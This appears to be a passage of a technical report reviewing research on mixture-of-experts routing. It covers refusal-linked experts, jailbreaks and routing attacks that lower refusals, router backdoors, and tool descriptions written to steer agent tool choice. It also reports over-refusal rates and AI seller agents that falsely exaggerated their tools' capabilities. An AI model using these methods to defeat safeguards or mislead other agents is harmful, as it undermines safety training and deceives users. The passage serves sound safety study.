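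*SAFEx* (2025) recorded which experts four models used for harmful requests, for the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and for harmless requests. To avoid chance results, it drew repeated samples and kept only the experts that were among the most used in every sample. It then disabled the experts that were heavily used for the plain harmful requests but not for the jailbreak versions.

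| Model | Experts disabled | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

Experts like these are *refusal-linked*, meaning that a model refuses harmful requests less often without them. Disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3's 48 layers has a large effect for such a small change, but the effect depends on which experts are disabled. When *SAFEx* chose 15 experts in Qwen3 without the repeated sampling, disabling them reduced refusals only to 86.6%. Qwen3 still refused more than 70% of harmful requests without its 12 refusal-linked experts, so most of its refusals don't depend on them.

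The experiment doesn't establish that the router chose these experts because the requests were harmful. *SAFEx* found that harmless requests produced similar routing to plain harmful ones, and its selection rule didn't exclude experts that harmless requests also used. Some refusal-linked experts may therefore be general-purpose experts that a jailbreak's unusual wording happens not to activate.

The same doubt applies to *jailbreak-linked* experts, which a model uses more when it complies with a disguised harmful request than when it refuses the plain version. These experts might help produce the harmful answer, or only process the disguise.

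*SAFEx* also argues that routing makes models more fragile. Jailbreaks reduced refusals by 48.4 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B but by 27.8 in Qwen3-32B, which has no router. Qwen3-32B also uses about ten times as many parameters for each token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of routing.

Fayyaz and colleagues looked for refusal-linked experts by pairing each harmful question with a refusal and with a harmful answer, running both versions through the model and comparing how often it used each expert on the response. Favouring the experts associated with refusals raised the share of safe responses by up to 20 percentage points, while favouring those associated with harmful answers lowered it by up to 41.

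Fayyaz and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on 50 requests. All of its responses were safe under a known jailbreak, and 90% were safe when the researchers changed only the routing. When they combined the jailbreak with the routing change, none were safe. They conclude that the router "implicitly treats safety as its own 'task'" and assigns that task to a small group of experts.

### Three probes that point to topic

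Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, propose instead that the router sends a request to the experts that suit its topic, and that those experts then produce either an answer or a refusal. If so, changing the topic should change the routing much more than changing the response does.

Two measures compare the routing in the two cases. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the router's probabilities token by token. It is 0 if they are identical and higher the more they differ. Expert overlap is how many of a layer's eight most-used experts are the same in both cases, averaged over the layers, so its maximum is 8.

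In the most tightly controlled probe, a model processed a harmful request followed by a refusal, then the same request followed by a compliant answer. The control compared refusals of two different harmful requests.

| Model | Divergence, refusal and compliance | Divergence, two refusals | Overlap, refusal and compliance | Overlap, two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0434 | 0.2466 | 7.92 | 5.34 |
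| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0054 | 0.0309 | 7.84 | 5.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0135 | 0.3491 | 7.18 | 6.71 |

For gpt-oss and DeepSeek, switching from refusal to compliance changed the routing far less than switching to another request. This is good evidence for the topic account, particularly because refusals tend to use similar wording whatever the request. The evidence from Qwen3 is less clear. Its divergence was about 26 times higher for the two refusals, but the overlap was similar in both comparisons. On average, 0.82 of the eight experts changed when the response changed, and 1.29 changed when the request changed.

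Another probe used harmless coding and translation tasks, with and without an added instruction that led the model to refuse. Adding the instruction produced a divergence of 0.0098 for coding and 0.0346 for translation, with overlaps of 7.04 and 7.68. When both tasks had the instruction and only the topic differed, the divergence was 0.3379 and the overlap fell to 2.93. The gap is large, but the probe measured routing only on the prompt, before the model wrote its refusal. Two versions of a coding task share most of their words, so their routing should be similar anyway.

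In the remaining probe, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate harmful intent from topic by rewriting harmful requests as harmless ones with nearly the same structure. For example, instructions for stealing someone's identity became instructions for getting a legal identity. The divergence within these pairs was 0.1006, compared with 0.2362 for random pairs of harmful requests and 0.2282 for random pairs of harmless ones.

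This divergence is smaller than the effect of topic but still more than 40% as large, and it comes from changing a few words. The paper lists only seven pairs. Some of them also differ in topic, such as a plan to turn a city into ruins and a plan to build a beautiful one, so the probe can't be used to tell how much of the divergence comes from intent.

*RARE*, by some of the same researchers, reports the three probes again, with the same results for the two prompt-based probes, so it adds no independent confirmation.

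### Why both findings can be true

Changing a router's choices can change whether a model refuses, even if the refusal itself arises inside the experts or elsewhere in the model. The router's role may be like that of a courthouse clerk who assigns cases to judges by subject. The clerk doesn't decide who is guilty, but reassigning a case to a different judge could change the verdict.

The two sides also measured different things. Fayyaz and colleagues compared refusals with harmful answers, as Zhang and colleagues did in their most tightly controlled probe. But Fayyaz and colleagues searched for the few experts whose use differed most, while Zhang and colleagues averaged over all the layers, which can easily hide a small group. For Qwen3, an overlap of 7.18 out of 8 means that about 0.82 experts changed in each layer, or about 39 of the 384 places across 48 layers. That is more than enough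 to include all 12 of the experts that *SAFEx* disabled.

This explanation works less well for gpt-oss-20b. The model has 24 layers, so an overlap of 7.92 out of 8 per layer means that only about two of 192 places change. However, the measure ranks experts by their use over the whole response, so it could miss an expert that matters only for the first few tokens, when the model starts either to apologise or to comply.

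Marbut and colleagues provide evidence that much of what makes a model refuse does not depend on the router's choices. They looked for signals in the hidden state that affect refusal and measured how much of the effect they could reproduce with a single expert's output. They recovered 78% on average when they could choose the expert from any layer, but only 54% in the layer where the overall signal worked best. The rest may come from attention or from earlier layers. When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) included safety rules, experts in that layer accounted for less of the effect, which suggests that the model applies such rules partly through attention.

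They also tested whether routing statistics identify the experts that matter for refusal. In gpt-oss-20b, the experts whose use differed most between harmful and harmless prompts carried a stronger refusal signal than randomly chosen ones. In Mixtral and the small open model OLMoE, they did not. One possible reason is that these experts help recognise harmful requests while others produce the refusal, a division that *SAFEx* also proposes.

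Disabling an expert can overstate or understate its importance. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) removed single experts associated with concepts such as religion or clock time. This didn't reliably harm predictions about those concepts more than removing a comparable expert did, perhaps because the rest of the model compensated. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that an expert is unimportant.

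A large effect may also reflect general damage to the model. When Zhang and colleagues applied the *SAFEx* intervention to five models, average accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.9% to 45.4%. A model weakened this much may refuse less partly because it does everything less well. Changing the routing as Fayyaz and colleagues had done lowered accuracy by 10.9 points. Zhang and colleagues had an interest in these results because they were comparing the interventions with their own method. Fayyaz and colleagues found almost no loss of fluency, but this is compatible with a drop in accuracy because fluent text can still contain wrong answers.

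A more direct test would keep the request the same and replace only the routing. *RouteVerify* (2026) did this for a different task, checking the steps of a solution. It replaced the routing in every layer with routing from another solution. In all nine models, this affected the result more than random replacements did. But in eight of them, routing from a similar solution to a different problem had a larger effect than routing from a paired solution to the same problem. Routing clearly influenced the models' judgements, but its effect didn't depend on the particular solution it came from. If refusal works the same way, changing the routing could disrupt it even though the routing contains no specific decision to refuse.

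In 2026, Xu, Belguith and colleagues (*RouteHijack*) and Fei, He and colleagues (*MISROUTER*) shifted routing, and with it refusals, by changing only the input, so protecting the weights isn't enough to protect the gate. Their results don't show where refusal happens, because changing the input also changes the hidden state that the experts and the attention steps receive.

### What routers respond to

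Routing may depend on more than a text's topic. Mixtral's developers found no obvious link between topic and the experts used, and the report on gpt-oss cited earlier found that texts with unrelated meanings could activate exactly the same experts. But Zhang and colleagues found very different routing for coding and translation.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) offer a way to reconcile these findings. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and grouped them by meaning. The features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a late layer of OLMoE. Features with a single subject would have formed one group and random features about 16.6,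 so each expert's features are somewhat related but don't share a single subject. For example, one expert responded both to certain commands in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce such odd combinations. First, herbs and C commands rarely appear together, so one expert can handle both without much interference. Second, training usually rewards the router for spreading tokens evenly over the experts, so if a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to divide each subject among many experts.

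On this account, changing a request from coding to translation changes many small features at once, which is why the routing changes so much even though there is no "coding expert". Harmful intent could be a feature that the router responds to but that has little effect on average. Routing depends on context as well as vocabulary. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" had only 14% of its experts in common at the first two routing steps. This is a single example, but it fits the idea that a router responds to the meaning a word has acquired from its surroundings.

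Much of what drives routing is still unexplained. Lasy and colleagues had a language model write a description of each expert, then tested how well another model could predict from the description when the expert would be active. For gpt-oss-20b, the descriptions scored 0.49 out of a possible 1. Lists of each expert's most common tokens scored 0.30, and always guessing "active" would score 0.26.

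Lasy and colleagues accept that removing a few experts can reduce refusals, but say this shows only that those experts take part in refusing. Each expert probably has many unrelated functions, which makes internal takeover harder to detect from activity alone. If a jailbreak-linked expert became more active over the course of a conversation, it might be gaining control, or the conversation might have moved to an unrelated topic that the expert also handles, such as cooking.

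## Changes to the router's weights: fine-tuning, safety training and poisoned models

The previous section treated the router's weights as fixed, but they change during training, and how they change depends partly on how often each expert has been used. They can change again when someone fine-tunes the model, trains it to refuse harmful requests or tampers with it.

### How popular experts become more popular

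The first section described how an expert with an early lead can come to receive more and more of the work. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, explain why a router and its chosen expert change together. When a token with hidden state h goes to expert i, the training step does three things:

1. It shifts the expert's input weights by multiples of h.
2. It shifts the router's weights for that expert, wᵢ, by another multiple of h.
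3. It leaves the unchosen experts and their router weights alone, as far as the main training objective is concerned.

If the expert helped with that token, its score rises for similar tokens and the expert gets better at processing them. The training step provides no information about whether an unchosen expert would have done better. This reinforcement is partly how experts come to specialise, so some of it is desirable, but it becomes a problem when a few experts receive nearly all the tokens.

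Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, works out when that happens in a model with two experts. Each expert's score rises when the router chooses it and otherwise decays. If y is the difference between the two scores, it changes on average at the rate

dy/dt = a·tanh(y/2T) − γy.

Here a is the strength of the reinforcement, γ is the rate of decay, and the temperature T sets how strongly the router favours the higher score. The difference between the experts' shares of the tokens is tanh(y/2T). Any imbalance dies away if a is below 2γT, but above that threshold even the slightest imbalance grows to a stable size.

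For example, let γ and T both equal 1, so the threshold is 2. With a = 1.5, the experts return to equal shares. With a = 3, the difference settles at about 2.58, and one expert receives about 93% of the tokens. A steady push towards the neglected expert, added to the right-hand side of the equation, reverses this imbalance only if it exceeds about 0.42. The new imbalance then persists after the push ends. The model treats all tokens alike, so it shows how a collapse could happen but not when a real router will collapse.

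*OLMoE* (2024), the report on the small open model of that name, suggests that routing in real models can settle early. After 1% of the model's initial training, up to about 60% of the router's choices of eight experts already matched its final choices, compared with 12.5% for random choices. An expert's early luck could therefore have lasting effects, although the router may also have quickly found a sensible division of labour.

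### How developers keep all the experts in use

Without any correction, some of OLMoE's experts became dead weight. The older remedy, which goes back to work such as Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, adds a penalty for uneven use to the training objective. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives its common form as

N(f₁P₁ + … + f_N P_N),

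where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i received and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gave it.

If four experts received 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the tokens, and their average probabilities were 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the penalty would be 4 × (0.42 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 1.84, compared with 1 for equal use. Training can adjust the probabilities smoothly but not the shares, because the router either picks an expert or doesn't. The penalty pushes hardest against the probability of the busiest expert.

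Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, found that a weak load-balancing penalty left the experts unbalanced and a strong one made the model worse at predicting text. Ahrac and colleagues' explanation is that the penalty shifts every expert's router weights in response to every token, including tokens the expert never processed. They trained two models from the same starting point, one with the penalty and one without. In the three layers they examined, the average similarity between different experts' router weights was 0.57 to 0.63 with the penalty and 0.13 to 0.32 without it, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The training with the penalty also included a second stabilising term, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

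The model without the penalty used a method that Wang, Gao and colleagues had introduced. The method adds a bias to each expert's score when the router chooses experts, but ignores the bias when setting their shares of the output. After each batch of text, it lowers the bias of every overused expert by a small fixed step and raises the bias of every underused one by the same step. If an overused expert scores 0.62 for some kind of token and an underused one scores 0.60, a step of 0.001 closes the gap by 0.002 per batch, so the second expert overtakes the first after 11 batches.

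In a model with three billion parameters, the busiest expert received 52% more than an equal share with the penalty and 4% more with the bias. Predictions were also slightly better with the bias.

The bias depends only on earlier batches so that it can't leak information about later tokens, which is a concern for any gate. A rival method, Expert Choice, balances the load perfectly by letting each expert pick a fixed number of tokens. But whether an expert picks a token can then depend on the tokens that follow, which the model is supposed to predict. Wang and colleagues calculate that in a nine-layer model with 16 experts per layer, routing could leak about 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next token.

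According to *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), the penalty was the most common remedy. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) both report combining the bias with a penalty on imbalance within each text. DeepSeek-V4's penalty is slight, while Beam's developers chose a relatively strong one to improve the balance on text unlike the initial training data. They also shrink the bias step to zero over training, because they think a constant step can overreact to unusual text once routing has settled. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) replaces the small steps with a direct calculation of the bias that would give an expert its quota.

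DeepSeek-V4's first few layers don't use a learned router. A fixed formula assigns each token to experts based on its ID in the vocabulary. No expert can influence this gate, and training can't bias it, but it ignores context, so the token "bank" goes to the same experts in "river bank" and "central bank".

Load balancing controls how many tokens each expert receives, but not which ones. An expert could keep its full share of tokens while no longer receiving any from harmful requests. OLMoE's developers left out the load-balancing penalty when they later trained the model to follow instructions, and the overall balance on that training data hardly changed. Two studies of refusals suggest that a stable overall balance can be misleading.

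### Safety training that works around unsafe experts

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied what happens when developers train a model to refuse jailbreaks. If training can change every parameter, it can reduce the error by changing the experts that help produce harmful answers. It can also reduce the error by routing jailbreaks to experts that already favour refusal, which leaves the original fault in place.

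Liang and colleagues use "safety-critical experts" for experts linked to jailbreaks, while other papers use the same phrase for experts linked to refusal. Advice to "protect the safety-critical experts" therefore means nearly opposite things depending on which definition is used.

To test for the shortcut, Liang and colleagues recorded which experts the original OLMoE used while reading each jailbreak. They then made the trained model use those experts while reading the prompt, and let it write its answer normally. They used three kinds of jailbreak. FlipAttack scrambles a request's characters, DeepInception hides the request in nested fiction, and Persuasion rewrites it as a persuasive appeal. The table gives the share of responses that a language model judged harmless. RASA is the researchers' training method.

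| Jailbreak | Before training | Full training | Full training, original routing | RASA | RASA, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

Restoring the original routing removed most of the benefit of full training for FlipAttack and Persuasion, and about half of it for DeepInception. The rest remained, so full training had also changed the experts somewhat, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. They saw a similar drop of about 40 percentage points in Mixtral and report the same shortcut in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

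The test might show harm even if there were no shortcut, because full training adjusts the experts to work with the new routing and the test forces the old routing on them. A random change in routing of the same size would have been a useful control. The test is also easy for RASA because there was much less to restore: RASA had moved the routing only a fifth to a ninth as far as full training had.

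Full training reduced the use of jailbreak-linked experts on jailbreaks by only 15–18%, so if rerouting explains the new refusals, it must depend on a fairly small number of important routing choices.

### Repairing the experts and the router in turn

RASA tries to close off the shortcut by never training the router and the experts at the same time. Each round works as follows:

1. Pair harmful requests that the model refuses with jailbreak versions that it answers, and discard any pair that doesn't fit this description.
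2. For each expert, subtract how often it is active on the plain requests from how often it is active on the jailbreaks. An expert with rates of 10% and 30% scores 0.2. Select roughly the top 10–15% of experts.
3. Freeze the router and train only the selected experts to refuse the jailbreaks.
4. Freeze the experts and train the router to treat the jailbreaks more like the plain requests.

Liang and colleagues ran three rounds. To find out which steps mattered, they also trained only the experts, only the router, or both at once, and tried the procedure on randomly chosen experts. The table gives results for OLMoE when trained separately on each of two kinds of jailbreak. "Over-refusal" is the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions that the model refused.

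| Training | FlipAttack: harmless | Over-refusal | DeepInception: harmless | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 17% | 10% | 17% |
| RASA | 100% | 12% | 100% | 12% |
| Experts only | 100% | 24% | 90% | 14% |
| Router only | 18% | 17% | 8% | 10% |
| Both at once | 94% | 23% | 92% | 20% |
| Random experts | 100% | 34% | 100% | 84% |
| All parameters | 99% | 72% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from training the experts. Adding the router step reduced over-refusal in these two cases but had a smaller effect, or none, in some others. Liang and colleagues conclude that training both at once also protects less well against other kinds of jailbreak, but several of their results for Qwen3 suggest the opposite.

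The router-only result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the shortcut. If the experts that handle refused requests already favour refusal, training the router to send jailbreaks to them should have produced more refusals. Instead, OLMoE gave more harmful answers to FlipAttack than before. Perhaps the training matched only the average routing and missed the choices that matter. Or perhaps full training succeeds because the router and the experts change together, and neither change would be enough alone.

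Liang and colleagues regard the random experts' success as further evidence of a shortcut, since the model became safer without any targeted repair. A simpler explanation is that many different experts can learn to produce refusals. If so, the jailbreak-linked experts would be a convenient place to make the repair, but not necessarily the source of the fault. In OLMoE, 86–96% of the selected experts were in the first four of 16 layers, which would also fit with these experts mainly processing a jailbreak's unusual wording.

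Two transplants provide better evidence that the selected experts matter after the repair. When Liang and colleagues restored only those experts' original weights, the share of harmless responses fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring the same number of random experts lowered it only to 92%. Copying only the repaired experts into the original model raised that model's share of harmless responses from 10% to 74%.

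Full training was also a weak baseline. After training on DeepInception, OLMoE refused every harmless question in the over-refusal test and scored about 1% on school maths problems, compared with 64% with RASA. A model that refuses everything will look perfectly safe on jailbreak tests. Gentler full training might have preserved more of the model's abilities and relied less on routing.

Training with RASA on all three kinds of jailbreak made 98–100% of responses harmless in OLMoE and Qwen3, but over-refusal rose from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen3. After full training, Qwen3's over-refusal rate was much higher, at 50–97%. RASA also protected poorly against kinds of jailbreak missing from its training. After training on Persuasion alone, Qwen3 gave harmful responses to every FlipAttack prompt.

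Liang and colleagues then designed an attack to steer requests away from the repaired experts. It succeeded 12% of the time against RASA, compared with 60% against full training and 85% against the original OLMoE. Attackers that adapted their approach over a conversation succeeded about half the time, even against a version of RASA extended for conversations.

The shortcut has a similar effect to internal takeover. One set of experts handles the cases that would have exposed a fault in another set, so training is less likely to correct the fault. The shortcut isn't internal takeover in the strict sense, though, because training redirects the requests and the experts that gain influence don't cause the change.

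### Fine-tuning that moves harmful requests

Routing can also shift when nobody is trying to change how a model handles harmful requests. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, call this *safety routing drift*. They measure it at the last token of a harmful request, where they compare the original router's probabilities p with the fine-tuned model's probabilities q:

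drift = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

Suppose three experts originally had probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If fine-tuning changes them to 55%, 35% and 10%, the drift is about 0.006. If it instead swaps the first two experts' probabilities, the drift is about 0.21. The measure shows how far the routing has moved, but not whether it has moved away from experts linked to refusal.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 5,500 ordinary instructions, and separately on 5,000 examples of a harmless task mixed with 500 harmful ones. Drift and the share of harmful requests that the models answered unsafely grew in both cases, but much more with the harmful examples. Drift and unsafe answers were strongly correlated across the stages of training. This is weaker evidence than it looks because both tend to rise as training continues, so almost anything else that grows during training would also correlate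 with unsafe answers.

In the main experiments, fine-tuning changed only a small set of weights added to the attention steps, about 0.01–0.02% of each model's parameters. The weights of the router and the experts stayed the same. Harmful requests reached different experts because the attention steps had changed the hidden state that the router receives. Fine-tuning can therefore change where a router sends requests even when the router's own weights are frozen.

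The remedy, SafeMoE, periodically interrupts fine-tuning to reduce the drift on 100 harmful requests. Before comparing the experts' probabilities, it can sharpen them so that the highest-scoring experts count for more. At one setting, an expert with twice another's probability would count as having four times as much. Kim and colleagues chose the strongest sharpening that lowered accuracy on the new task by no more than about 1%.

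The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that models answered unsafely after fine-tuning with harmful examples. The first three models were also learning to summarise dialogues, while the last two received only harmful examples.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 1 |
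| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 |

SafeMoE added about 2% to OLMoE's training time. A simpler defence, mixing safe examples into the training data, reduced unsafe answers only to 46% in OLMoE and 25% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but to 11% in Qwen1.5-MoE. SafeMoE also worked when fine-tuning could change all of OLMoE's parameters, including the experts.

The results show that the penalty works. Kim and colleagues also take the last result as confirmation that routing is central to safety, but the penalty may preserve more than routing. To keep the router's probabilities the same, training has to preserve some of the hidden state, and this may also preserve signals that the experts and attention steps use to detect harmful requests. A useful control would preserve an equally large part of the hidden state that doesn't affect the router's probabilities. If that prevented unsafe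 answers just as well, routing would matter less than Kim and colleagues suppose.

SafeMoE keeps a model close to its original routing, so it can't be expected to fix faults the original model had. When Liang and colleagues tried it against jailbreaks, the share of OLMoE's responses that were harmless rose by only six to eight percentage points. SafeMoE suits a company that lets customers fine-tune a model and wants it to keep refusing what it already refuses.

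### Models with a poisoned router

A publisher can also change a model's routing deliberately before releasing it. The usual aim is a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Trigger the Straggler* describes two earlier backdoor attacks on mixture-of-experts models. BadMoE modifies the router and some rarely used experts so that triggered inputs produce the attacker's chosen output. BadSwitch links its triggers to experts that have an especially strong effect on the task.

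Rarely used experts are a natural place to hide changes to a model. Ordinary inputs seldom reach them, so changing one may have little effect on the model's normal test results. Load balancing during the original training leaves fewer such experts, but it doesn't prevent a publisher from changing the model afterwards.

*Trigger the Straggler* introduces Load Hijack, a router-only attack that aims to overload one machine rather than change what the model writes. Across three models and four text datasets, the altered routers sent 92–96% of the expert assignments for triggered inputs to a few experts the attacker had chosen. For ordinary inputs, those experts' share stayed close to normal. In a test of Mixtral on four processors, triggered inputs made the slowest responses take 43% longer to begin and reduced the amount of work the system handled by 14%.

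The researchers first trained Mixtral's router to favour the chosen experts when the trigger was present, but it then sent those experts every assignment, with or without the trigger. Adding the standard load-balancing penalty made no difference. The router stopped sending ordinary inputs to those experts only after the researchers added training aimed specifically at those inputs.

In that experiment, it was easier to give some experts control everywhere than to confine their control to one situation, which is mildly encouraging for anyone looking for accidental takeovers. A feedback loop that merely favours an expert does not itself confine that expert's control to narrow limits, so the takeover may well show up in ordinary usage figures. But the evidence comes from one model and one attack. Normal training also penalises changes that disrupt ordinary text, which could confine a takeover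 without anyone intending it.

Even the finished attack made Mixtral noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, although the model's scores on two multiple-choice tests barely changed. An operator could also detect the attack by counting the assignments each processor received. With four processors, an alarm that went off when one received more than 32.5% of the assignments detected the attack if at least a fifth of the requests contained the trigger, but not if only a tenth did.

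After an alarm, the operator can retrain the router on ordinary text with the load-balancing penalty, even without knowing the trigger. This took 2.8 hours for Mixtral and reduced the chosen experts' share of triggered assignments from 94.5% to 24.3%, almost exactly the normal level. The same penalty had failed to contain the attack during the attacker's own training. Retraining the router would be less reliable against an attack like BadMoE because it would leave the altered experts in the model.

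## Tools that write the description they are chosen by

A person needs access to a router's weights to change them. An AI agent's choice of tools is easier to influence, because each tool's author writes part of what the agent reads when it chooses.

### How an agent picks a tool

The common standard for connecting tools to agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, describe its parts. The *host* is the application a person uses, such as a coding assistant. A *server* is a program that offers one or more tools, and a *client* inside the host manages the connection to each server. A choice then runs as follows:

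1. When a server connects, it sends the name of each tool, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs the tool accepts.
2. The host gives this text to the language model along with the user's request.
3. The model picks a tool whose description seems to fit the request and writes the inputs for it.
4. The server runs the tool and returns a result.

The model never sees the tool's code, and the protocol doesn't check whether the description is true. If there are too many tools to list, a search can first shortlist the ones that best match the request, as *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) describes. The tool author's description can then influence both the search and the model.

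In this report's terms, each tool is a component, the language model is the gate, and the descriptions are part of the gating signal. An agent needs some information about its tools to choose among them, whereas ArmoRM's gate could work without the answers it helped to score.

The influence usually comes from the tool's author, who is an outsider, so it isn't internal takeover in the strict sense.

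### When the tools do the same job

If several tools are equally good, a reasonable baseline is that an agent chooses each equally often. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected five real tools for each of ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation. A language model revised the name and description of one tool, the target, for up to ten rounds, and the researchers kept the version that the agent chose most often. They also tried adding the same few sentences of praise to every target's description. The table gives the target's average share of the agent's choices.

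| Model | Original text | Revised text | Fixed praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20% | 82% | 69% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 19% | 74% | 76% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20% | 51% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19% | 49% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 46% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20% | 34% | 38% |

Sneh and colleagues averaged over all five tools, whose shares must add up to about 100%, so the average for the original text would be near 20% even if a model always chose the same tool. The figures for that text therefore don't show that the models were impartial beforehand. The increases are still large, and on five of the six models the fixed praise worked better than the tailored text, so influencing this gate takes very little skill.

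In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight kinds of server, each competing with five others that did the same job, so an equal share would be 16.7% of choices. All five models chose the server nearly every time when its description contained blunt praise. With subtler advertising language, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it 92% of the time and three other models between 63% and 79%, but GPT-4o chose it only 22% of the time, close to an equal share. Many results were exactly 0% or 100%, so a model that prefers one description seems to keep choosing it. The ten requests for each server therefore provide less evidence than ten independent choices would.

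Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran each test ten times in *MCPXKIT*, a toolkit of 31 kinds of attack on MCP. Wording that promoted a tool succeeded in 50–90% of runs, and wording that discredited its rival succeeded in 80–100%. These figures are harder to interpret without a rate for neutral wording, because if an agent had only two tools, it would pick each one 50% of the time by chance.

In the most recent of these studies, *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) offered agents 10 or 20 tools, including one genuine tool for the task and an imitation. The imitation's description was optimised and hard to notice. Llama-3.3-70B chose the imitation 88–89% of the time among 10 tools and 80% among 20. Four models not used to develop the descriptions chose it 82% of the time on average, and GPT-5 chose it in up to 92% of tests.

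Since most of the other tools were unsuitable, the fair baseline is 50%, not 10% or 5%. In a harder version of the test, three genuine tools could do the job, which lowers the baseline to 25%. Agents still chose the imitation 76% of the time.

### When the tools differ

Wording matters more to the user if it can make an agent choose a worse tool. In *Advertising to Agents*, Haochuan Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models pairs of tool listings and added praise that contained no checkable information. When the tools were equivalent, combining several kinds of praise raised a tool's share of selections from 53% to 96% on GPT-5.4-nano and from 47% to 90% on GPT-5.4-mini. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped about as much as a single superlative.

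Praise never led either model to choose a tool that didn't cover the required region or language. But it raised the rate at which nano chose a tool with too low a numerical limit from 16% to 51%. The worst case was a request involving a 300 MB file, where nano chose a tool with a 5 MB limit in 80% of trials. Without praise, it still chose that tool half the time, perhaps because the rival's limit was in gigabytes and the comparison took an extra step.

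Authors usually know their tools best, and an honest description is useful. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence of this. The study ran ten real data-collection tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram on every target to establish which questions each tool could answer. Agents that read only the vendors' descriptions picked a suitable tool for 87–89% of the Amazon questions, compared with 28% for random choice and 98% for perfect choice. A gate that ignored self-description would have lost most of this improvement over random choice.

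Tang and colleagues then gave each tool a seller agent, which could rewrite its description before each of 19 further rounds. The agent saw a sample of its tool's output, all the current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only instruction was to get its tool selected more often.

Sellers running on all five models tested began to claim that their tools returned data they usually didn't. With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild and buyers did about as well as before. In 11 of these 16 markets, buyers did slightly better because the longer lists of claims also contained useful facts. Sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash exaggerated much more and copied the most popular descriptions until the tools were hard to tell apart. Buyers then chose the first tool listed 61–79% of the time. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, and from 77% to 40%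 on Instagram.

These markets are closer to internal takeover than a vendor's one-off advertising is, because each tool had an agent that adjusted the gating signal, the tool's description, according to how often the gate had chosen that tool. The researchers told the agents to get their tools selected but did not tell them to make false claims. Adding one sentence that asked for accurate claims made the exaggeration mild, even with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the vendor decides whether to include that sentence.

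### Why authors exaggerate anyway

Haochuan Wang uses a simple model to explain why exaggeration is hard to stop. On nano, praise multiplied the odds of selection by about 23, so a praised tool should be chosen over an otherwise equal plain one about 23 times out of 24. The table gives an author's share of the traffic.

| Author's description | Rival's is plain | Rival's has praise |
|---|---|---|
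| Plain | 50% | 4% |
| With praise | 96% | 50% |

Adding praise gains the author 46 percentage points whatever the rival does. If both add it, each is back at 50% despite the extra writing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an author can escape it only if praise stops working.

Promotional text may sometimes stop working without intervention. When Wang, Li and colleagues added it to six of eight competing servers, three of the five models chose a plain server every time, and their generated explanations cited a preference for the most straightforward tool. The researchers tested only one kind of server, though, and the opposite can happen, as it did in the Amazon markets.

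### Agents that choose other agents

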